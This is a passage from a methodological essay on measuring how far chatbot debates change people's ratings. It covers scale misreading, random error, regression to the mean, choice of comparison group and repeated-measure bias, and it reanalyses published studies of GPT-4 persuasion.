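This error is larger than the 0.14-point shift towards the personalised GPT-4 in Salvi and colleagues' study. A comparison group would remove it if its members made the same mistake equally often.

Five people in a hundred is probably too high an estimate of how many answer by mistake on a scale that runs the usual way. Pielot and Callegaro (2024), in *Did You Misclick?*, tested satisfaction questions with five options in a vertical list. When the list began with the most satisfied option, 90 per cent of people said they were satisfied. When it was reversed to begin with "very dissatisfied", 82 per cent did, and the share choosing "very dissatisfied" rose from 0.5 to 5 per cent. In another study, they asked people to verify their answers, and about half of the "very dissatisfied" choices on the reversed list turned out to be unintentional. Applied to the 5 per cent,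 that would be two or three people in a hundred. The reversed layout went against what people expect, so the usual order should produce fewer slips.

Even people who read the scale correctly tend to favour options near its start, as *The Impact of Scale Direction on Data Quality* discusses. Reversing the scale's direction between the two ratings could by itself shift the average.

Accidental answers at the wrong end of the scale don't average out if the chatbot always argues against the participant's stated view, as it did in Jiang and colleagues' study. Someone who first answers 5 and then accidentally answers 1 seems to have been persuaded by the chatbot. Someone who first answers 1 but means 5 gets a chatbot that argues for the view they already hold. When they correctly answer 5 afterwards, they also appear to have been completely persuaded.

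Standard statistics may not reveal these misreadings. Gelin, Beasley and Zumbo (2003), in *What is the impact on scale reliability and exploratory factor analysis*, examined what happens when some respondents can't follow the scale. On scales with four or more points, their wrong answers had little or no effect on coefficient alpha, a common measure of how consistently people answer a set of related questions. A good alpha therefore doesn't show that everyone read the scale the right way round.

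### Answering a different question

A participant can also use the scale correctly but rate the wrong thing. After arguing with a chatbot for ten minutes, they might think a question about confidence is asking them to rate the chatbot. Suppose ten people in a hundred are still at 5 but answer 3 because they think the chatbot argued moderately well. The average falls by 0.20, as much as when five people read the scale backwards. Subtracting the average of a comparison group that had no conversation removes none of this error, because that group had no chatbot to rate. A placebo conversation on an unrelated topic would probably remove only part of it.

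How persuasive people find a case can differ from how far it moves them. Jiang and colleagues describe a participant who marked a chatbot message as persuasive but came away with their original view reinforced. Among participants whose opinion changed, half of the chatbot's appeals to logic preceded a shift in what the person wrote, but people marked only 34 per cent of these appeals as persuasive. The researchers asked about the chatbot's persuasiveness separately, after the final opinion ratings. Asking that question first might help, because people would have already judged the chatbot before rating their own view, but it could also influence that rating.

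Participants may also take "confidence" to mean self-assurance. Someone might rate how boldly they would defend their view, and a debate is good practice for that. Their self-assurance could rise while their belief in the answer falls. The question "How sure are you that yes is the right answer?" is harder to misread.

Other people don't read the question at all. Random clicks on a 1-to-5 scale average 3, so among people who started at 5, they look like a two-point loss of confidence. If ten in a hundred of these people clicked at random, the average would again fall by 0.20. Among people who started at 1, random clicks would look like a gain.

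Participants may also use their own chatbot in another window. If they paste in the question and copy out the reply, the researcher can't learn what they think from either the rating or the written reason. Rules meant to exclude people who make little effort don't help much here. Jiang and colleagues excluded participants whose messages or notes averaged fewer than 40 characters, but any chatbot easily exceeds that length, so the rule is more likely to exclude someone who writes briefly than someone who copies from a chatbot. The problem could be worse in the debate group, where participants have more to write and so more reason to want help.

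### What written answers add to the ratings

The study by Jiang and colleagues, from the CHI 2026 conference on human-computer interaction, is useful here because it includes text as well as numbers. The researchers collected the opinions participants wrote before and after the conversation, and everything participants typed during it.

The ratings alone show little. The ordinary and personalised chatbot groups moved only 0.12 and 0.18 points more than the comparison group, and both differences could easily be due to chance. The paper calls the change negligible, which is slightly stronger than the data support. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, the ranges of effects reasonably compatible with the results, run from −0.22 to 0.46 and from −0.19 to 0.54, so an effect of about half a point is still possible.

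To analyse the text, the researchers had another model, GPT-4.1, compare each of a participant's messages with their next one and label the person as moving towards the proposal, moving away from it or not moving. The comparisons included the opinions participants wrote before and after the conversation. Shifts were most common early on, and their share fell by about 1.6 percentage points per turn. Jiang and colleagues conclude that people were quite flexible during the conversation even if they ended up reaffirming their original view. Two ratings can't show this, because someone who wavers and then returns to their original view gets the same change score as someone who never moved.

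I would expect some of that flexibility to be politeness.

Someone who writes "fair point" may be conceding one argument without changing their mind about the proposal. The labels also contain errors. A human reviewer disagreed with about 10 per cent of those given to participants' messages, which could account for many of the apparent shifts if real ones are rare. The decline over time may partly reflect a change in who was taking part, since only some participants reached the later turns.

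Written opinions are not easy to turn into numbers either. Two people rated the stance of 50 arguments written by the chatbot from 1 to 5. Their agreement was 0.66 on Cohen's kappa, which is good but well short of perfect. It is easier to tell from a text which side someone is on than whether their stance is a 4 or a 5.

The final survey also included a question about why the AI had or hadn't changed participants' minds. The paper doesn't report the answers, which could have helped distinguish people who had encountered a good argument from people who had misread the scale.

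### Catching misread answers

Researchers can catch some misreadings before the study begins. In *Does the Number of Response Categories Impact Validity Evidence in Self-Report Measures?*, Abulela and Khalaf recommend interviewing a varied sample of potential participants about how they understand the options. A few such interviews would probably show that people interpret "Neutral" confidence differently.

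During the study, the form can repeat each answer in words: "You answered yes, and you are completely sure. Is that right?" Pielot and Callegaro did something similar when they asked people to verify their answers. This check should catch most cases where people read the scale backwards or misclicked. The form should repeat only the current answer, because pointing out that it differs from the first one would encourage people to make the two match. Both groups need the same check, and the researcher should keep the original click as well as the correction.

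Asking for a short reason also helps catch misreadings. If someone rates their agreement 1 and writes that trackers keep children safe, they have probably read the scale backwards. Jiang and colleagues required at least ten characters, which is enough for "I like them". An answer like that shows which side the person is on, but not how strongly they agree with it.

Researchers can also flag pairs of ratings that mirror each other around the midpoint, such as 5 and 1 or 4 and 2. A flag is a reason to check the written answer or ask the participant, but it isn't enough to justify deleting the data. Someone who really changes sides, as Ben did, can produce the same pair on an agreement scale. Deleting every reversal would remove the people the chatbot persuaded most.

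For the same reason, researchers should fix their exclusion rules before they see the results. Otherwise they may unintentionally choose the rules that give the more interesting answer. Rules that depend on what happens after random assignment need particular care. In Jiang and colleagues' study, exclusions reduced the comparison group from 89 to 83, the ordinary chatbot group from 88 to 84 and the personalised chatbot group from 89 to 82. These losses are small, but people who type short messages to a chatbot may differ from people who write a short note alone, so the remaining groups may be slightly less alike than the groups originally assigned. Reporting the result with and without the excluded participants would show whether the exclusions matter.

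## Random error and the comparison group

People who read the scale correctly and answer carefully may still give a different number the next time a researcher asks. Ana, who wavers between 3 and 4, could do so without having changed her mind at all. Psychologists describe such ratings with a simple equation:

observed rating = true value + error.

The true value is the average rating Ana would give if she answered the same question many times, with no memory of having answered it before. The error is the difference between a particular answer and that average, caused by things like a passing thought or the need to pick a whole number. If Ana's true value is 3.5, a rating of 4 has an error of +0.5 and a rating of 3 has an error of −0.5.

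### One person's change and a group's change

Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point and a reliability of 0.80. Real differences between people then account for 80 per cent of the variance (the standard deviation squared), and error accounts for the other 20 per cent, so the error has a standard deviation of √0.20, or about 0.45 points.

A change score contains the errors from both ratings. If the two errors are independent, their variances add, so the combined error has a standard deviation of √0.40, or about 0.63. Among people whose true value stays the same, about 95 per cent of change scores should lie within 1.96 × 0.63 = 1.24 points of zero. Ana's fall of one point is inside that range, so random error alone could explain it. A fall of two points would be outside it, but in a study of 200 people who had not changed, roughly ten would have scores outside the range by chance.

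Averages are much more informative, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Among 100 people, the error in the average change has a standard deviation of 0.63 ÷ √100, or 0.06 points. If their ratings fell by one point on average, chance would not plausibly explain the drop.

Reliability can also be worked out for the change scores themselves. If the two sets of ratings have the same variance and independent errors, it is

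reliability of change = (average reliability of the two ratings − their correlation) ÷ (1 − their correlation).

If each rating has a reliability of 0.80 and the first and second ratings have a correlation of 0.70, the reliability of the change scores is (0.80 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70) = 0.33. It is low because subtraction removes what the two ratings share, which is mostly real differences between people, and keeps the error in both. If each rating has a variance of 1, the change scores have a variance of 2 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.60. Error makes up 0.40 of that, and real differences in how much people changed make up the other 0.20.

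Two thirds of the variation in change scores is therefore random error. This matters most to researchers who want to know what kind of person a chatbot persuades. If open-mindedness correlated at 0.50 with real change, it would correlate at only about 0.29 with the change scores, even if open-mindedness were measured perfectly.

The average change in confidence can be a good estimate even when the change scores have low reliability. If a debate lowered everyone's confidence by exactly half a point, people would not differ in how much they changed, so the reliability of the change scores would be zero. The average would still be a good estimate of the half-point fall.

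### How reliable single questions are

A reliability of 0.80 is optimistic for a single opinion question. Among the seven-point scales that Alwin and Krosnick examined, only the fully labelled ones averaged close to that. *Reliability of the core items in the General Social Survey* covers 293 questions from a large American survey that interviewed the same people three times. Of these, 21 per cent had a reliability above 0.85, 24 per cent were between 0.70 and 0.85, and more than half were below 0.70. Factual questions, such as those about religion or family background, were generally more reliable than subjective ones, so opinion questions are probably overrepresented among those below 0.70.

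With a reliability of 0.60, the range that covers 95 per cent of chance changes widens from 1.24 points to 1.75. With a reliability of 0.50, it widens to 1.96 points, nearly half the length of a scale from 1 to 5.

These figures don't transfer perfectly to a debate experiment. *Estimating Reliability in Cross-National Longitudinal Survey Measures* notes that researchers who correlate two interviews usually assume that nobody's true opinion changed in between and that nobody remembered their first answer. Real change makes a question look less reliable than it is, and memory makes it look more reliable. In a debate experiment, only minutes separate the ratings, so a bad mood or an odd reading of the word "confident" may affect both. An error that is the same in both ratings cancels out when one is subtracted from the other, which would make change scores less noisy than the formula implies.

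In practice, change scores are quite noisy. Those in the working paper by Salvi and colleagues had a standard deviation of about 1.2, compared with 0.77 in the example above. Some of that spread presumably reflects real differences in how people respond to a debate, but nobody can tell how much from two ratings per person.

Asking several questions about the same opinion reduces random error. The average of *k* equally good questions, each with reliability *r*, has reliability *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Averaging three questions with reliability 0.60 would give a reliability of 0.82. *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, a repeat of an earlier experiment on vaccine myths, replaced single questions with sets of questions for this reason.

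### When people change without any argument

A study of false beliefs illustrates how much ratings can change without any intervention. Psychologists had long worried about a "backfire effect", in which correcting a false claim makes people believe it more. In *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (2022), Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues asked people to rate their belief in 21 false claims from 0 to 10, and to rate them again three weeks later. One was that Marmite, a British yeast spread, is mostly meat. Some participants read a correction after first rating each claim, while the others only gave the two ratings.

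In Swire-Thompson and colleagues' first experiment, with 388 people, an average of 12.65 per cent of those who read a correction raised their belief in the false claim by two points or more. Among those who read no correction, 24.03 per cent did. Without that comparison group, a researcher might conclude that corrections backfire on one person in eight. The team ignored one-point rises because someone whose belief was 7.5 might round down the first time and up the second.

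People who read corrections and people who did not took part at different times in that experiment, so the groups might have differed in other ways. The second experiment assigned 532 people at random and had much the same result. (The text reports a higher share of increases without corrections but prints 14.05 per cent for that group and 24.82 per cent for the other, so the two numbers seem to have changed places.)

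Claims with less reliable ratings "backfired" more often, meaning that a larger share of people believed them more after a correction. Across the 21 claims, the correlation between reliability and this share was −0.61 in the first experiment and −0.73 in the second. Backfiring had no clear relation to how important people considered a claim, although theories of the effect had predicted one. Low reliability may mean that people had no settled view on a topic, such as the ingredients of Marmite.

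Some of the movement without corrections was systematic. Average belief rose slightly, by just over 0.2 standard deviations, probably because claims seem more plausible the second time people see them. Asking a question twice can therefore shift the average answer as well as add random error.

The same caution applies to counting people who come out of a debate surer than before, like Carla.

### Why extreme ratings drift back

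Someone who gives a 5 may be at 5, or may be at 4.5 and have had a confident moment. Upward errors are therefore more common than downward errors among people who give a 5. Those errors will not recur, so the group's second ratings will be lower on average, an effect called regression to the mean.

If the average and the spread of the ratings stay the same, and the relationship between first and second ratings is roughly a straight line, the expected second rating is

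average + correlation × (first rating − average).

If the average rating is 3.5 and the correlation between the first and second ratings is 0.70, people who first gave a 5 should average 3.5 + 0.70 × 1.5 = 4.55 the second time, a fall of 0.45 points without any persuasion. People who first gave a 1 should rise to an average of 1.75.

Regression to the mean cancels out across all participants, so it does not distort an average taken over everyone. It becomes a problem when a study recruits only people with strong opinions, or reports that the most confident participants lost the most confidence. A researcher who wants to recruit only confident people can reduce the problem by selecting them with one rating and then collecting another to use as the "before" rating, because most of the regression will happen between those two ratings.

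The problem is less obvious when a chatbot always argues against the participant, because any drift towards the middle is then a drift towards the chatbot's side. Suppose a quarter of participants give each of the agreement ratings 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the correlation is again 0.70. On average, ratings of 5 fall by 0.6 points and ratings of 1 rise by 0.6, while ratings of 4 fall by 0.3 and ratings of 2 rise by 0.3. All of these movements count as positive, so participants appear to move an average of 0.45 points towards the chatbot even if it persuades no one.

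Salvi and colleagues' study avoids this by assigning sides at random. Among people who start at 5, the drift counts as +0.6 for the half whose opponent argues against their view and −0.6 for the half whose opponent argues for it.

A randomly assigned comparison group also corrects for regression to the mean, because its members' ratings regress just as much. If people who started at 5 average 4.25 after the debate, and those who started at 5 in the comparison group average 4.55, the debate lowered ratings by 0.30 and regression accounts for the other 0.45. When the chatbot always opposes the participant, the researcher has to score both groups by movement towards the opposing side, which in the comparison group is the side the chatbot would have taken.

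Jiang and colleagues ignored the direction of change, which makes error harder to remove because positive and negative errors both count as movement and no longer cancel. With the combined error of 0.63 from earlier, people who had not changed at all would appear to move by 0.50 points on average. If a chatbot shifted everyone by 0.30 points, that average would rise only to 0.56. The shift towards the chatbot could therefore have been larger than the small gaps of 0.12 and 0.18 points that Jiang and colleagues found between their groups.

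### Choosing a comparison group

Any randomly assigned comparison group removes the effects of wavering and regression to the mean, provided its members wait as long between the two ratings as the people who debate. The other effects it removes depend on what its members do between ratings.

| What the comparison group does | What subtracting its change removes | What the treatment effect still includes |
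|---|---|---|
| Gives both ratings, with no conversation | Chance changes and the effect of answering twice | Everything about the conversation, including the time spent on it |
| Has a placebo conversation | Also tiredness, typing and the experience of using a chatbot | Thinking about the topic, and the arguments |
| Reads a text on the topic | Chance changes, thinking about the topic and, if the content matches, the arguments | The exchange itself, including having to reply |
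| Debates a person | Chance changes and the general effects of debating | Differences between the chatbot and the people |

If ratings stay the same without a conversation, move by 0.3 points when people read a text and move by 0.4 when they debate a chatbot, the chatbot's effect is 0.4 points compared with no conversation and 0.1 compared with the text. A politician worried about propaganda would probably want the first number, and a campaign choosing between a chatbot and a leaflet would want the second.

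To isolate the effect of conversation, a study has to compare the chatbot with a text that matches its arguments. Otherwise the chatbot could have a bigger effect just because it had better arguments, or more of them. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, which tested messages of about 200 words, suggests that longer dialogues may persuade people more than such messages do. But a long dialogue usually contains far more than 200 words of argument, which could explain any such difference.

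A placebo conversation controls for more than no conversation does, but it doesn't remove demand effects if participants can tell which conversation is supposed to change their minds. It can also affect the ratings itself. For example, a pleasant chat about holidays might put people in a good mood, which might make them feel surer of everything. Including both a placebo group and a group with no conversation would reveal this, but would require more participants.

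### Subtracting the first rating or adjusting for it

With a comparison group in place, a researcher can analyse the ratings in two main ways. One is to compare average change scores. The other is a regression, which predicts the second rating from the first and from the group a person was in:

second rating = *a* + *b* × first rating + *effect* × group.

"Group" is 1 for people who debated and 0 for the comparison group. The coefficient *b* is estimated from the data and measures how much of a difference in first ratings carries over to the second. Using change scores is equivalent to setting *b* to 1, which assumes that the whole difference carries over.

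Random assignment makes groups similar but rarely identical. Suppose the debate group happens to start 0.2 points above the comparison group and the debate has no effect. With a correlation of 0.70, only 0.14 points of that lead should remain in the second ratings. Comparing change scores would make it look as if the debate lowered ratings by 0.06 points, while the regression would account for the shrinking lead and show no effect.

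Over many repeated experiments, change scores and regression would both give the right answer on average, but the regression estimates would vary less. If the before and after ratings have the same spread and a correlation of 0.70, the leftover variance is 2 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.60 for change scores and 1 − 0.70² = 0.51 for the regression. Using the regression therefore takes about 15 per cent fewer participants for the same precision.

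Neither change scores nor regression can replace random assignment. If people who volunteer for debates average 4.5 both times and people who decline average 3.5 both times, the change scores correctly show no effect. The regression predicts that the one-point gap will shrink to 0.7, so it wrongly estimates that the debate had an effect of 0.3 points. If the researcher had instead put people in the debate group because their first rating was high, the regression would be right and the change scores would be misleading. Researchers often can't tell from the ratings alone which of these situations applies.

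### Ordered answers with uneven steps

Both methods treat every step on the scale as the same size, although the ratings guarantee only an order.

An ordinal model assumes that people have a continuous opinion that the researcher can't see, and that four cut-offs divide it into five ratings. The cut-offs don't need to be evenly spaced. In place of the average rating, the model works with the odds that a person ends up above each cut-off: above 1, above 2, above 3 and above 4. In simplified form, the model in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* is

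ln(odds of a second rating above *a*) = constant for *a* + contribution of the first rating at *a* + effect of the opponent,

where ln is the natural logarithm and *a* is 1, 2, 3 or 4. The effect of the opponent has no *a* attached to it, because the model assumes that it is the same at all four cut-offs. Statisticians call this assumption proportional odds.

Salvi and colleagues tested the proportional odds assumption and found that the opponent's effect met it but the first rating did not. They therefore used a "partial" proportional odds model, which let the first rating's contribution vary from one cut-off to the next.

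The extra flexibility may not always be worthwhile. Inerle, Pauly and Berger (2026), in *A Simulation Study to Compare Inferential Properties when Modelling Ordinal Outcomes*, compared several ordinal models with an ordinary linear one on simulated data and argued for the plain proportional odds model. A linear model's results are much easier to interpret, because they are in scale points rather than odds.

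### What an 81.2 per cent rise in the odds means

The published study by Salvi and colleagues covers 600 debates, with 150 in each of four conditions. Participants debated either a person or GPT-4, and the opponent either had personal information about them or did not. Each condition had 50 debates on each of three sets of ten topics, which were sorted by how strongly people tend to feel about them.

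Salvi and colleagues analyzed 750 of the 900 participants. They counted both people in ordinary human debates, but where one debater had received information about the other, they counted only the person without it, to match the debates with GPT-4. Since two people in the same debate influence each other, the margins of error allow for their answers being related.

The odds of greater agreement were 81.2 per cent higher with personalised GPT-4 than with human debaters who had no personal information (95 per cent confidence interval 26.0 to 160.7 per cent). The estimates for the other two conditions, +21.9 per cent for GPT-4 without personal information and −15.7 per cent for human debaters with it, were both compatible with no difference.

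An increase of 81.2 per cent means that the odds are 1.812 times as high at every cut-off. It doesn't mean that GPT-4 persuaded 81 per cent of people, or that agreement rose by 81 per cent. The change in scale points depends on how a person would otherwise have answered. The table applies this increase to two hypothetical participants, one undecided and one settled, with higher ratings meaning more agreement with the opponent.

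| Participant and opponent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided, against a person | 15% | 25% | 20% | 25% | 15% | 3.00 |
| Undecided, against personalised GPT-4 | 8.9% | 18.0% | 18.4% | 30.5% | 24.2% | 3.43 |
| Settled, against a person | 1% | 3% | 6% | 85% | 5% | 3.90 |
| Settled, against personalised GPT-4 | 0.6% | 1.7% | 3.5% | 85.5% | 8.7% | 4.00 |

The undecided participant's chance of ending above 3 rises from 40 to 55 per cent, and their average rating rises by 0.43 points. The same change in the odds raises the settled participant's average rating by only 0.10 points.

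Salvi and colleagues also ran a linear regression, which they consider less suitable for such data but easier to understand. They estimated that personalised GPT-4 had an advantage of 0.36 points over a human debater (confidence interval 0.12 to 0.60). That is less than a tenth of the range of the 1-to-5 scale, and about 0.3 standard deviations of the individual changes. The effect is modest for one person, but it could matter in a close election if it lasted and carried over to votes.

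The article's abstract reports that GPT-4 with personal information was more persuasive 64.4 per cent of the time when the AI and the human were not equally persuasive. This figure is the odds converted into a probability, 1.812 ÷ 2.812. If we pair an undecided participant from the table who debated a person with one who debated GPT-4, both or neither end above 3 in 49 per cent of pairs. Only the one who debated GPT-4 does in 33 per cent, and only the one who debated a person does in 18 per cent. Among the pairs where the two differ, the one who ends above 3 debated GPT-4 in 64.4 per cent.

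This condition is easy to leave out when citing the result. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* omits it, reporting that GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4 per cent of the time. In the example with the undecided pair, the share of all pairs in which GPT-4 is more persuasive is about half that.

Salvi and colleagues have since withdrawn their claim that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal information than without it (p = 0.04). *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) replaced this result in September 2026 with a difference of 48.7 per cent in the odds, a confidence interval from −2.9 to 127.6 per cent and a p-value of 0.07. Personal information may well help GPT-4, but the study doesn't establish that it does. GPT-4 beat human debaters clearly with the information and not clearly without it, but that doesn't show the information helped,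 because the gap between a significant result and a non-significant one may itself be due to chance.

The human opponents used for comparison may not have been good debaters. They were ordinary people on Prolific with a few minutes to write, and many had to defend a view they didn't hold. When Salvi and colleagues kept only the debates in which the opponent's assigned side matched their real opinion, the advantage of personalised GPT-4 was 122.8 per cent. This suggests that insincerity does not explain the human debaters' weaker performance, though the interval, from 6.2 to 367.3 per cent, is too wide to support much more.

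Participants also recognised GPT-4 about three times in four, and those who thought their opponent was an AI moved further towards its position, perhaps because conceding to a machine is less embarrassing. Adjusting for this belief reduced the advantage only slightly, to 70.2 per cent. But participants formed the belief during the debate, and some may have guessed "AI" because the arguments were good, so the adjustment can't fully separate the effect of the belief from the effect of the arguments.

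### Small groups

In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 83 students who discussed whether economic growth can help environmental protection. A chatbot built on GPT-3.5 argued both sides with 29 of them, disagreed with everything another 27 wrote, and agreed with everything the remaining 27 wrote. The researchers asked the students for their position before and after the chat and sorted the answers into support, opposition and no clear stance, rather than collecting ratings.

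| Chatbot | Students | Changed position |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 29 | 9 (31%) |
| Opposing | 27 | 16 (59%) |
| Reinforcing | 27 | 9 (33%) |

A third of the students changed position after talking to a chatbot that agreed with them. Some may have talked themselves out of their view, but many were probably unsure to begin with, and moving from "agree" to "not sure" counted as a change. Without the other two groups, the 59 per cent who changed position after talking to the opposing chatbot would look like a much bigger effect than it is.

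The difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was only just statistically significant, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 3 to 53 percentage points. If one of the 16 students had kept their position, the p-value would have risen from 0.03 to 0.06. Song and colleagues also compared three pairs of groups, which makes a significant result by chance more likely. They used a stricter threshold of 0.0167 to allow for this when they analysed how students talked, and the difference in changed positions would not have met it.

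The difference between the opposing and reinforcing chatbots (59 against 33 per cent) was not statistically significant, although a summary table in the paper lists it as if it were. The difference is fairly large, but the groups are too small to tell whether it is due to chance.

Ratings carry more information than a yes or no, but they would not rescue a study of this size. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent power, which means that a real effect of a given size would produce a significant result in 80 per cent of studies. For two groups of *n* people each, the smallest difference in average change that meets this standard is about

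2.8 × standard deviation of the change scores × √(2 ÷ *n*).

With 28 people per group and a standard deviation of 0.9, that is 0.67 points, nearly twice the advantage of personalised GPT-4 over human debaters. With the standard deviation of 1.2 in Salvi and colleagues' working paper, it would be 0.90 points.

| People per group | Smallest detectable difference, SD 0.9 | Smallest detectable difference, SD 1.2 |
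|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 150 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| 500 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

Even Salvi and colleagues' study was not large by this measure. It compared 150 people who faced personalised GPT-4 with 300 who faced an ordinary human opponent, enough to detect a difference of about 0.34 points. The comparison between GPT-4 with and without personal information had only 150 people on each side and could reliably detect only differences of about 0.39 points or more, which helps explain why the corrected result is inconclusive. For the topics people felt most strongly about, the estimated advantage over human debaters was 64.2 per cent and not significant. The interval, from −14.7 to 216.1 per cent, includes both no advantage and an advantage much larger than the overall figure, so the result isn't evidence that strong opinions are harder for GPT-4 to change.

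A small study that finds a significant effect will usually exaggerate it. With 28 people per group and a standard deviation of 0.9, a difference has to reach about 0.47 points to be significant. If a chatbot's true effect were 0.2 points, every significant result in its favour would be more than twice the true effect.

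## How the first rating affects the second

When Ana gives her second rating, she may well remember her first. If she said 4 out of 5, she might say 4 again to avoid looking fickle, or she might take the repeated question as a sign that her answer should have changed. Comparing her group with one that has no debate cancels out any effect the first rating has equally on both groups. But if giving a first rating makes people respond less or more to the debate, it changes the treatment effect itself, because only one group has a debate to respond to.

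### Repeating an answer and revising it

Anchoring is the pull of an earlier number on a later one. If Ana can't decide whether she is now a 3 or a 4, she may settle on 4 because that number is already in her head. Consistency pressure has the same result, but it arises because people like to think they know their own minds. McDonald and Hanmer (2023), in *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*, note that giving a new opinion can feel like admitting that the old one was wrong, so people may dismiss an argument they would otherwise have accepted. The pressure is probably stronger when people have committed to more than a number. Jiang and colleagues, for example, had participants write down a reason for their opinion before debating it.

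A simple model treats the second rating as a mixture of what a person now thinks and what she said before:

second rating = (1 − *w*) × current judgement + *w* × first rating,

where *w* is the weight of the first rating, between 0 and 1. The change score is then (1 − *w*) times the real change. If *w* is 0.2, a real fall of one point shows up as a fall of 0.8. Changes in the comparison group shrink by the same factor, so the treatment effect does too.

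Asking again can also have the opposite effect. McDonald and Hanmer suggest that people don't expect a survey to ask for the same information twice, so they look for a reason when one does. If they have just read an argument, the obvious reason is that the researcher wants to know what they think of it. They may then give the argument extra weight, or rate the argument instead of the policy. People who find disagreeing unpleasant may also use the second rating to be agreeable, which is close to a demand effect.

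Being asked the same question again can seem like an invitation to revise, and this is hard to miss in a debate study, where the second rating follows ten minutes of argument about the question. Comparing the debate with a placebo conversation doesn't remove this effect, because someone who has just chatted about holidays has no new argument to take into account when asked again.

Anchoring can also involve a number from outside, such as a confidence level that the chatbot states. Suppose Ana rates her confidence at 80 out of 100, the chatbot says it is 60 per cent sure of its own answer, and its arguments don't move her at all. If she gives its number a weight of 0.2, her second rating is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 60 = 76. Her own first rating would have held her at 80, but the chatbot's number makes her look slightly persuaded. Someone who started at 40 would rise to 44. (A slider's starting position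 is another outside number, but it should pull both ratings in much the same direction if it stays the same.)

Some of the movement toward the chatbot's stated confidence may be sensible, since a well-informed speaker's confidence is some evidence. A researcher can measure the total effect of stating a number by having the chatbot give one in a random half of the debates. That would not show how much of the effect was anchoring and how much was people learning from the number.

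### Experiments with and without a first rating

Researchers can test what a first rating does by randomly assigning some people to give their opinion before and after an argument and others to give it only after. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) did this in six experiments on political opinions, reported in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*. The estimated effects did not differ significantly between the two designs, but they were much more precise with a first rating. Detecting an effect of 0.20 standard deviations with 80 per cent power would take about 1,000 people without a first rating and between 200 and 600 with one, depending on how closely the two ratings correlate.

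By January 2025, at least 88 studies had cited Clifford and colleagues to justify asking participants for a rating twice. But six experiments of ordinary size can easily miss a modest bias, and their experiment on foreign aid had already shown signs of smaller effects when participants gave a first rating.

McDonald and Hanmer found larger effects when people answered repeatedly. They ran two experiments in 2021 with about 2,000 American adults each, one on making Washington, D.C. a state and the other on letting the government negotiate drug prices. Some participants read one argument or none, then gave their opinion once. Others gave their opinion first, then read one argument for the policy and one against it, in random order, and answered again after each.

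| Argument | Change in support, one answer per person | Change in support, repeated answers |
|---|---|---|
| D.C. residents pay federal taxes | +5.6 points | +9.5 points |
| D.C. officials have had corruption scandals | −2.2 points | −9.2 points |
| Price negotiations could limit access to new drugs | −23 points | −51 points |

The points are percentage points of support. Only the gap for the drug argument was clearly larger than chance would produce (p < 0.01). The p-value was 0.07 for corruption and 0.31 for taxes. Support for the drug policy started at about 95 per cent in both versions. After the argument about access, it was 72 per cent among people who answered only once and 42 per cent among those who had also answered before the argument, so a majority supported the policy in the first group but not in the second.

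The largest test comes from Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*. In the summer of 2024, 13,163 American adults each took part in six short experiments. Participants gave their opinion only once in two of the experiments, chosen at random for each person, and twice in the other four.

Three of the experiments gave different people different information. One told some participants that foreign aid is about 1 per cent of the federal budget, another told some which party favours importing prescription drugs from Canada, and a third gave people either good or bad news about genetically modified organisms. The other three varied the wording of the question, for instance asking about spending on "welfare" or on "assistance to the poor", and people who answered twice saw both wordings. The participants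 came from Prolific, from a similar service called Lucid, and from AmeriSpeak, a randomly recruited panel.

Six experiments in three samples gave 18 comparisons. In 16 of them, the effect was smaller when people had already answered once. Across all 18 combined, the reduction was 20 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 11.5 to 28.5 per cent). Only five of the 16 reductions were statistically significant on their own, which helps explain why Clifford and colleagues saw no clear bias in six experiments. In one large exception, on Prolific, the effect of placing a proposed methadone clinic further from people's homes was 76.5 per cent larger when people answered twice.

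Collecting a first answer also cut the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, by a median of 49.4 per cent. A debate study is more like the three experiments that gave different people different information, where the median cut was 41 per cent. Across those three, the combined reduction in the effect was 21 per cent, almost the same as overall.

Jordan and colleagues conclude that the gain in precision usually outweighs the bias. Their study appeared in the *American Political Science Review* in 2026 under a more cautious title, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*. The abstract under that title recommends asking twice in "many" applications, while the earlier manuscript's abstract said "most".

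### Why did the drug argument work so differently?

The sample is unlikely to explain the large gap between a 20 per cent reduction and a doubling. Jordan and colleagues found no significant differences between their three samples, and people who took many surveys showed about the same reduction as people who took few. McDonald and Hanmer recruited their drug-price participants through Lucid, which Jordan and colleagues also used.

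The gap between the two questions doesn't explain much either. McDonald and Hanmer asked their questions back to back and warn that this limits how far their result applies. Jordan and colleagues varied the gap at random, from nothing to about 20 short items. A longer gap reduced the effect slightly more, by about 1.2 per cent of the average effect per item, even though researchers usually separate the questions so that people forget their first answer. Jordan and colleagues treat this as negligible. Over ten items it adds up to 12 per cent, which isn't trivial next to an overall reduction of 20 per cent, but even 20 items would account for only about a quarter of the average effect. The estimate is also uncertain, because people with long gaps had usually answered other repeated questions in between and may have got used to them.

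The two studies also made different comparisons. McDonald and Hanmer compared people's later answers with their own first answers, and had no group that answered repeatedly without reading an argument. Their 51 points therefore include any effect of repetition, though it's hard to believe that repetition alone would turn many people against a policy that nearly everyone had just supported. In Jordan and colleagues' three information experiments, both groups answered twice, so the effect of repetition cancels out when the groups are compared.

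A more likely explanation is the sequence of arguments combined with the topic. Someone who answers, reads a reason, answers again, reads another reason and answers a third time will soon notice the pattern and begin to hear the question as asking about the latest reason. Many people had probably never considered that lower drug prices might have a downside, so they had little reason to defend their first answer. McDonald and Hanmer deliberately chose issues on which people didn't yet have firm opinions. No experiment has yet varied the number of arguments and the topic separately, so this remains a guess.

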